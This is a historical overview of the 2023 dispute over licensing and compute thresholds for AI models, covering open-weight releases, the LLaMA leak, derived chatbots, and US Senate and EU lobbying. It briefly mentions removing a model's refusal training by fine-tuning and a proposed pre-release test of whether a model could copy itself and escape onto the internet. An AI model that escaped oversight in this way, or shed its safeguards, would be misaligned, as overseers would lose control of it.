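# The 2023 open-source campaign against AI licensing and compute thresholds

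## What open models, licensing and compute thresholds are, and who took part

The 2023 open-source campaign against AI licensing and compute thresholds was a set of overlapping efforts by companies, non-profit groups and academics to block or narrow two proposed controls on advanced AI. Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a powerful model. This is different from a copyright licence, which sets the terms on which others may use a work. A compute threshold would impose legal duties on any developer whose training run used more than a set amount of computation. Opponents, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the French startup Mistral, mainly argued that such rules would make it impractical to publish models for others to download and would leave the technology to a few large firms. "Campaign" is a convenient name for these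 efforts, which had no common headquarters. The participants wrote about different laws and often disagreed. Some rejected licensing outright, some never mentioned it, and one group of six organisations asked EU lawmakers to add a threshold.

### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights (or parameters), a very long list of numbers set by training. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a file, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run and alter the model. The 2023 dispute concerned foundation models, known in EU law as general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A frontier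 model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time.

OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4. People use the model through ChatGPT or a programming interface, and it runs on machines that OpenAI controls. The company can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or change the model for everyone at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use or the training data is secret. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what this makes possible. Users can train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on cheaper machines. They can also run it offline, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an outside firm. Researchers can study the model's internals and repeat an experiment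 years later, because nobody can withdraw their copy, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few universities or small firms could build a substitute.

A developer that releases an open model permanently loses control of it. The developer can ask websites to stop distributing the file, but existing copies remain and users can share them directly, as happened after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. By default, the developer also can't see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies know which models their customers run and could help with monitoring, though this wouldn't cover copies on users' own machines. Users can also fine-tune away the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, although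 closed models that allow fine-tuning have a similar weakness. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can't make everyone with a copy install the fix. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats this as central to the risk.

People cannot tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. A reporter investigating Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into glamorous portraits, found that it sexualised women. She could trace this to particular pictures only because LAION, a non-profit, had published the image collection used to train the underlying model, Stable Diffusion. The stricter term "open source AI" therefore refers to a model that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Few of the famous "open" models of 2023 met that standard, and their critics soon called this misuse of the label "open-washing". Supporters of regulation also used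 the label loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, applied "open-source" to any model with a public architecture and public weights.

Because an open model cannot be recalled once it is released, much of the later argument was about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed marginal risk as the right measure and found, in early 2024, that existing studies were too weak to establish it for most kinds of misuse. Both sides therefore had little evidence while the rules were being developed.

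### The first calls for control

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its more capable successor, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its longer-term demands included new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Some objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* replied that the computation spent on a training run was a good proxy, and that a pause could apply above some threshold. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*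 proposed an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for projects above a certain level of capability or computing resources. It said that companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should not face "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

### Licensing

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest early account of how a licence might work. Its two dozen contributors worked at universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models more narrowly than common usage does, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

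Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. To get and keep a deployment licence, a company would have to show that it met set safety standards before it offered a new model widely, much as a drug maker must complete trials before it sells a medicine. A development licence would apply before training. The developer might have to prove that it could protect the weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of a planned training run. The argument for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before any launch, and that companies use new models internally well before the public sees them. Regulators require permission to experiment less often than permission to sell, but the United States certifies experimental aircraft and registers and inspects most laboratories that hold certain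 dangerous pathogens.

They did not ask for all this at once. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could burden the AI systems of that time out of proportion to their risks.

None of this mentions a ban on open weights, but the standards that a licence would enforce could still prevent some open releases. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release, repeat the risk assessment when someone discovers a new capability, and update the safeguards accordingly. A company with a closed model can do all of this, but a developer that has published the weights can only reassess the risks, because it cannot change the copies already in circulation. A regulator who applied the standard strictly would therefore have to refuse a licence for any open release that might later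 prove dangerous. In 2023, nobody could say how strictly a regulator would apply it.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines which developers a rule applies to. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication. Chips perform enormous numbers of these while training a model.

Engineers can estimate the total for a language model from two figures, its parameters and the number of tokens in its training (counting repeats). The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, so 4 more. That gives

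training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Suppose a startup trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training run would use an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The startup can check this estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second, so 2,000 of them running at half that speed would take about ten weeks. The run would fall below both the 10^25 threshold that the EU later adopted and the 10^26 threshold in the American executive order of October 2023. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which exceeds only the EU threshold.

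The European Commission (2025) now gives this formula in its guidance to developers but cautions that it suits only some models. The main exception is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. Using the smaller number and 17 trillion tokens, the paper calculates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

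People also disagree about what compute to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning before release and generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to it and downstream users keep fine-tuning the model. Yet they also report that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, a large gain that a count of operations would not reflect.

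One reason to use compute as a measure is that Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computation grows. By their equation, ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, though particular abilities can appear without warning. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, that a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model, and that, because large runs are expensive, the duties fall on those who can afford them. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for danger. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and would base the choice of safeguards on tests of the model itself.

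A compute threshold can be used without licensing. A company that crosses the threshold might only have to notify the government, so people could oppose either policy without opposing the other.

Open models pose a problem for compute thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold and estimated that this much compute would cost roughly $100 million or more. They noted that someone could download a model trained with slightly less compute and train it further until the total exceeded the threshold. One remedy they suggested was minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. Groups that released open models therefore had reason to worry about a threshold they had no prospect of reaching themselves.

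### Who took part, and what they stood to gain

Meta, the largest participant, made most of its money from advertising and had no significant business selling access to its models. Giving the weights away therefore cost it little revenue and put pressure on competitors that charged for theirs. A developer can also use outsiders' work on a public model in its own products, as Seger and colleagues pointed out, and releasing the model may improve its reputation. IBM sells software and consulting to large organisations, and since 2019 it has owned Red Hat, which built its business on free software. Customers who can choose among many open models still need someone to install and maintain them.

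The platforms' business depends on open releases. By mid-2023, Hugging Face hosted over 250,000 models on its website, the main place to share them. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had nearly 1.8 million machine-learning projects. A rule that deterred people from publishing would have left both companies with less to host. GitHub's position was odd because it belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

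The non-profits had less money at stake and more reason to fear paperwork. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers, became a legal entity after nearly three years, and released more than two dozen language models using donated computing time. LAION compiles public datasets, and Creative Commons writes the standard licences under which people share text and images. In July 2023 these three signed *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with GitHub, Hugging Face and the European advocacy group Open Future. The signatories objected to duties that would need a permanent compliance staff, such as keeping documentation for ten years. But they wanted basic obligations for every foundation model on the market, and heavier ones only for models in commercial use or above a threshold. They left the EU's planned AI Office to set the threshold and did not specify its unit. Mozilla,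 the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had argued for two decades that no single company should control access to the web, and in 2023 it started an AI company.

Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023 and raised about $113 million that June. Offering its models as free downloads was a quick way for the unknown firm to win users from OpenAI. Fixed compliance costs would be a bigger burden for it than for an established rival.

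Several of these participants accused the other side of regulatory capture, in which firms shape, to their own benefit, the rules meant to restrain them. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this charge in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues had listed capture, and the concentration of power in licensed companies, among the dangers of their own proposal. OpenAI had reason to welcome the rules because it would have been well placed to obtain a licence, and Meta had as much reason to resist them. These motives don't settle whether licensing would have worked.

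Academics wanted models they could examine without a company's permission. Their objections carried weight because they had no product to sell, but they did work with people from the companies. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper has 25 authors, including professors from Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley and employees of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company.

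## The LLaMA leak and the models built on it, February to May 2023

At the start of 2023 anyone could download several large language models, including BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but none matched the best closed models. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models for researchers. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few outsiders could afford to train or run a large model, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and false information. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it offered the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, under a licence limited to non-commercial research. Applicants could come from universities, government, civil society or industry.

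The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues explained in *LLaMA* (2023) why Meta's team kept them small. Earlier research on getting the most from a fixed training budget had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters. The team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. Reaching a given score this way costs more in training, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics chip. If Meta had made only very large models, few people could have used the files, and the leak would have mattered much less.

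All of LLaMA's training text came from public sources. Web pages made up 82 per cent of it. Code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5 per cent each, and scientific papers and question-and-answer sites supplied the rest. Publicly available text can still be under copyright. Touvron and colleagues described the books from Project Gutenberg as public domain but made no such claim for Books3, the other book collection they used.

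The LLaMA paper's main result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. It scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which GPT-3 had scores, by margins that ranged from wide (78.1 against 60.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions) to tiny (79.2 against 78.9 on a sentence-completion test). It also scored 46.9 per cent against 43.9 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 65-billion-parameter model did well against the best closed research models of 2022 but trailed two of them on MMLU, which the team thought might be because it was trained on far fewer books. The team took the rival models' scores from those models' own papers. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and the paper did not compare LLaMA with ChatGPT.

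### The leak

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official release, compared it with the leaked files for The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and found that they matched.

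Meta did not say who was responsible. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice, for its article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. The company asked GitHub to remove at least one copy, saying it infringed copyright. That copy went offline, but the takedown did not affect the torrent. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

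The files were still of little use to most people. Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text but not to answer questions as ChatGPT does. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint" because most people did not own machines that could run the largest version.

Programmers loosened that constraint for the smallest version, LLaMA-7B, within days. A free program called llama.cpp could run the model after quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser number. At the usual 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B takes up about 13 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up a little over 3, with some loss of accuracy. Willison recorded the results by date in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March a user reported running the model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory,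 at ten seconds per token, or more than ten minutes for a fifty-word answer. The next day another programmer released Dalai, which installed LLaMA on an ordinary computer with two typed commands. By 14 March somebody had the model producing a token a second on an old phone.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how a Stanford group had turned the raw model into a chatbot for under $600. The group used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model from the same family as ChatGPT, which produced 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the collection, which took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100.

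Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while the original training of LLaMA-7B had taken 82,432 by Meta's count. Alpaca's price therefore covered only the last step of its development. The Stanford group relied on two expensive models from large companies, using Meta's LLaMA under a research licence and OpenAI's model through a paid service. The group could not offer Alpaca commercially, because Meta's licence forbade it and OpenAI's terms banned the use of its outputs to develop competing models.

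The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the other model's 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised, and admitted that the test might be too small and too narrow. It covered single requests, such as drafting an email, with no follow-up, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. A tie on easy requests doesn't mean much, because two models of quite different ability can both write a decent email. Alpaca had learned to answer in OpenAI's style, but it made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. In one example it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, although the capital has been Dodoma for decades.

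Stanford also put a demonstration online, with a content filter and a watermark in the text. It took the demonstration down on 21 March, as The Stanford Daily reported in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The group cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The training data and code stayed public. At the launch, the researchers had written that users could get round both safeguards by training their own model.

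Students and professors at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities released Vicuna on 30 March. They had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, for around $300, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the project's announcement, claimed in its title that the chatbot had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. A note marked by an asterisk acknowledged that this was based on a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

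GPT-4 judged that evaluation, reading pairs of answers to 80 questions and giving each answer up to ten points. Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent. That percentage makes Vicuna sound better than it was, because raw LLaMA-13B, with no chatbot training, got 513 points, about three-quarters of ChatGPT's total. The scores also depended on which models were compared. Vicuna got 704 points when paired with an Alpaca model and 638 when paired with ChatGPT. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 was a poor judge of code and mathematics, which were among Vicuna's weak subjects. And because Vicuna, like Alpaca, had been trained on OpenAI's outputs, GPT-4 could easily have overrated its answers for their style.

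The models showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to turn the leaked LLaMA weights into a usable assistant, but not that the assistant could equal ChatGPT.

### What each side made of the leak

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, responded to the leak by predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open release a terrible idea. The events of March supported at least his premise that a developer cannot take a model back. Meta had screened applicants, restricted use by licence and sent takedown notices, but people were running LLaMA on their phones eleven days after the torrent appeared. If nothing works after the weights are out, any check has to come before release. The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in July would have been such a check, and would have addressed this sort of failure directly by requiring companies to prove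 they could protect their weights. By then, two American senators had written to Meta about the leak.

Supporters of openness thought the leak had not caused the serious harm that some had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan, who later argued against licensing, pointed out that experts had long forecast a wave of malicious use of language models, but "there don't seem to be any documented cases". Di Ferrante thought that open systems would prevent a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. The leak also suggested that restricting access mostly inconvenienced people who obeyed the restrictions. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak, and in July the company released a successor, Llama 2, on much looser terms.

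Although Biderman led one of the main groups releasing open models, she thought the leak would do harm, because companies would share less if they could not trust academics to respect their conditions.

The leak is weak evidence for either reading. Meta had given copies to people outside the company, so the incident shows little about whether a firm that never lets its weights leave its own machines can keep them secure. The lack of documented misuse in the first days of March was equally weak evidence, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not count spam websites or cheating students as malicious use, and the victim of a phishing email rarely learns which model, if any, wrote it.

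A compute threshold would also not have covered LLaMA. At six operations per parameter per token, LLaMA-65B took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly an eighteenth of the threshold that the EU later adopted. Even the lowest threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open releases, a hundredth of 10^26, was nearly twice as high. A supporter of licensing could reasonably answer that LLaMA was not dangerous enough to need a licence and that the worry was about its successors. But then the leak showed only how the danger they had in mind might arise, and was not an instance of it.

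Alpaca also posed a problem for companies that kept their models closed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, noted that the Stanford group had copied much of a closed model's behaviour just by paying to query it. He therefore thought that keeping the weights secret protected less than it seemed to. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quotes him as saying that if OpenAI managed to block the commercial sale of such imitations, they would appear on BitTorrent instead.

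### "We Have No Moat"

On 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document that an unknown person had shared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) said in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified the document. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, who had posted the memo internally in early April. "We aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI", he wrote. He argued that open-source developers had been overtaking Google and OpenAI while the two companies watched each other.

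Google employees shared the memo thousands of times before it leaked, and Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting piece of writing about language models he had seen in a while. The memo helped opponents of licensing make their case. If the leading firms had no technical advantage left to protect, they would benefit greatly from a legal one, in the form of a licence that small rivals could not get.

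Sernau's memo was one employee's opinion. Patel and Ahmad published it with a warning that it did not represent Google and that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Sernau was also forecasting a commercial contest, and tests like those of Alpaca and Vicuna could not show who was winning it. The "third faction" he described had built its best models on LLaMA, which Meta had developed using 2,048 high-end chips for about five months. Volunteers could improve LLaMA cheaply but could not have developed it themselves. Whether free models kept up would depend on a rich company continuing to release them.

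### LAION's petition and its letter to Parliament

LAION wanted to remove that dependence. On 29 March, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) published *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*. They asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. The laboratory would have at least 100,000 of the best AI chips, almost fifty times as many as Meta had used for LLaMA, and would release its models as open source. They called the pause "understandable but untenable", arguing that companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the ability to check what was being built.

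The petitioners supported controls on high-risk work, which would take place in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous pathogens, under rules set by democratic institutions. They did not explain how a laboratory that publishes its models would decide which ones to withhold, and most of the later dispute was about this question. The petition had gathered 3,627 signatures when it closed in June, but openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records that the organisers never submitted it.

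LAION next turned to the AI Act, the EU's proposed general law on AI, on which the European Parliament was settling its position. Open Future noted in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that neither the Commission's original proposal nor the member states' position had treated open-source systems as a separate category. Members of Parliament were now expected to add duties for foundation models. On 28 April, LAION announced an open letter in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). The letter's supporters included ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories; the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies; and Robin Rombach, one of the developers of Stable Diffusion.

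In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION and its supporters argued that researchers can audit an open model, that small firms can build on one without depending on a few suppliers, and that a company can adapt one without sending its data to anybody. Rules that treated every foundation model as high-risk would, they feared, make open development in Europe impossible and leave the continent reliant on foreign firms. They made three requests:

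- that open-source developers should reasonably be able to comply with the Act, with exemptions "where appropriate" from rules designed for closed services;
- that duties should be in proportion to the actual risk of a model;
- that the EU should build public supercomputers for AI research.

The signatories said they welcomed regulation, and they mentioned neither licences nor compute thresholds. They used "open source" to mean a release that included the data and training code as well as the weights, so LLaMA would not have qualified for the exemption they wanted. They listed the computing resources used to train and run a model as a factor in its risk, along with the size of its dataset and its purpose. A compute threshold is a cruder version of the same idea, and in July LAION was one of the six organisations that asked for one.

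## Licensing proposals in Congress and the open-source reply, May to November 2023

While LAION was lobbying the European Parliament, the American argument over licensing reached the Senate. On 16 May 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. None of them represented the groups best known for publishing open models, though Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, sent a letter for the record.

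### What the three witnesses wanted

Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He agreed that a new agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them, even if that put a company out of business.

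Another senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, asked each witness to propose specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed the licensing agency, tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent audits. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, Altman answered that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do at the time.

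Marcus supported the agency and would have given it at least as much power. He wanted it to work like the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to something like 100 million people, and the agency would monitor the system afterwards and could recall it. A recall would do little about an open model already in circulation. A limit based on the number of users would also be hard to apply to open models, because a developer can't count the people running a file that anyone can copy.

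Montgomery argued for what IBM called precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous, and leave the technology itself alone. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, publish how their systems performed on tests for bias and other effects. Under such rules, most duties would fall on the hospital or bank that uses a model, so the developer who published it would have much less to fear. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke and help with election fraud, so it's hard to sort models by use in advance.

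IBM opposed a new agency, but its witness, Montgomery, left room for one. Asked whether there should be an agency, she said "I don't think so", because existing regulators could act in their own fields. Graham found it hard to believe that such a transformative technology needed no agency of its own. Montgomery was less firm about licensing, saying that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Later Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency alongside existing regulators. "Oh, absolutely", she replied, although she then spoke mostly about Congress having the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

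### Whom a licence would have spared

Altman told the senators several times that he did not want to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He indicated how the law could spare them when Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him what it should cover. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computation that goes into a model. The government would have to adjust the threshold, he said, and might have to lower it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to draw up but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he offered a model that could manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour and one that could help create new biological agents.

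The two examples would have produced very different licensing regimes. Few models could plausibly help design a pathogen. But earlier in the same hearing, Altman had told the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of "these models" to persuade and manipulate voters in the coming election. If that ability triggered a licence requirement, existing models, including some open ones, might already need a licence, and it would be difficult to argue that licensing was only for future models. Altman said he was improvising and offered to send a more careful answer.

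Peter Welch of Vermont then asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might impose rules that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one couldn't. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but that open-source projects would also have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can do great harm too. Later that month, in its post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI proposed sparing such projects burdensome audits as well as licences. The two positions may be compatible, since Altman had not told Welch what the smaller projects would have to comply with, but his testimony gave volunteer groups less reassurance than the post did.

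Both versions would exempt weak models but not powerful ones, even those with public weights. EleutherAI could carry on as before, while Meta, which had the money to build a leading model and might give it away, would need permission. If the threshold fell over time, it would eventually cover smaller groups too, and the successful ones would reach it sooner. The "no moat" memo, which had leaked twelve days before the hearing, mattered to opponents because an exemption for weaker models would be of little use if open models were about to catch up with OpenAI's.

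Marcus wanted the agency but warned of regulatory capture. He said lawmakers might create rules that looked strict but whose only effect was that smaller companies couldn't afford to comply. Hawley thought federal agencies were usually captured by the industries they regulated. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that without money and scientific expertise an agency would be no match for the companies' own scientists.

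In answer to Booker's questions about corporate power, Altman said he expected only a small number of companies to train the most advanced models. He saw some benefit in that, because the government would have fewer of them to watch. He argued that AI would still reach everyone because thousands of businesses could cheaply build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which also let the company keep safeguards in place. Developers of open models meant something different by "democratise", because this access was on OpenAI's terms.

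### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). Parts of their letter resembled LAION's arguments. They accepted that openness helps outsiders find and fix a model's weaknesses, and that concentrating expertise in a few firms could stifle competition.

The senators' main argument against Meta was that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors", whereas a company can still correct a closed one. They limited the comparison to "this stage of technology's development", but released copies would remain available at any stage. This argument is the strongest part of the letter because it does not depend on how much misuse had occurred by June.

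The evidence of actual harm was weaker. In Blumenthal and Hawley's example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote one. This was predictable, since Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse. The example is also weak evidence of marginal risk, since a swindler can write such a note unaided, though a model could produce thousands of them. The other uses of LLaMA they cited were automated conversations on Tinder and Stanford's short-lived Alpaca demonstration.

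The senators also wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes that featured women "96% of the time". The headline of the article they footnoted gave a different statistic, that 96 per cent of deepfake videos on the internet were pornographic. The senators also acknowledged that criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. They showed that people misuse both open and closed models, but did not measure how much an open release adds to the misuse.

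The senators disputed Meta's description of the event as a leak and put the word in quotation marks. They argued that the company should have known the files would spread and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine questions, including whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an interface or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also asked whether it had a policy for withholding models based on, for example, their capability at particular tasks or their number of parameters. Parameter count would have been a poor guide to capability, as LLaMA-13B's results against the much larger GPT-3 had shown.

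The senators did not propose a licence in the letter, but their argument about correction gave them an obvious reason to want a check before release.

### The case for permission in advance

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard three witnesses who developed that reasoning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and called for mandatory testing of powerful new models. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued for limiting who could access the most powerful systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a regulator with the power to remove dangerous systems from the market.

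Supporters of licensing could argue that the alternatives offered in May were not enough. Montgomery's rules for particular uses would bind a bank or an employer, which can be identified and penalized, but an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model would ignore them. Hawley had proposed letting injured people sue AI companies, and he thought the threat of a huge judgment would make the companies careful. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on misinformation mass-produced by a foreign government. Paying damages after a disaster also would not take the model that caused it out of circulation.

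This argument is strongest for the rare model that could help cause a catastrophe, where even one mistaken release might be too many, and much weaker for a model that writes spam. It also assumes that officials could identify a dangerous model before its release, but tests for this barely existed in 2023. A regulator unsure of its tests could approve a dangerous model or refuse many harmless ones. Altman had hoped to avoid such refusals by setting the threshold high.

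In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, an organisation of young activists, published a joint letter in favour of licensing. They wanted it to address both the harms AI was already causing and the larger dangers they expected. By covering both, they hoped to end a long quarrel between people who worried about discrimination and deepfakes and people who worried about catastrophe. The licence they proposed was also broader than the one Altman had described to Hirono.

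### The September framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for an AI law in early September. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, dates it 7 September. The first of the outline's five parts proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

The senators proposed requiring licences for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and for companies developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with the oversight body.

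A licence would require a company to register information about its models and to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. It would also report on technical developments and economic effects such as job losses.

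The regulator's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture and stop people moving back and forth between the regulator and the industry. These rules were a response to the doubts Hawley had expressed in May. The second part of the framework included his preferred remedy, which was to let injured people sue.

The senators' choice of GPT-4 as the example went against what Altman had told Hirono, because OpenAI was already selling that model. They also adopted neither of the tests he had offered Ossoff. The published text has no compute figure and no list of dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have had to guess whether its model was "sophisticated". GPT-4 clearly was, but LLaMA was a less clear case, because it was general-purpose and the senators had called it "advanced" in June, yet it was much weaker than GPT-4.

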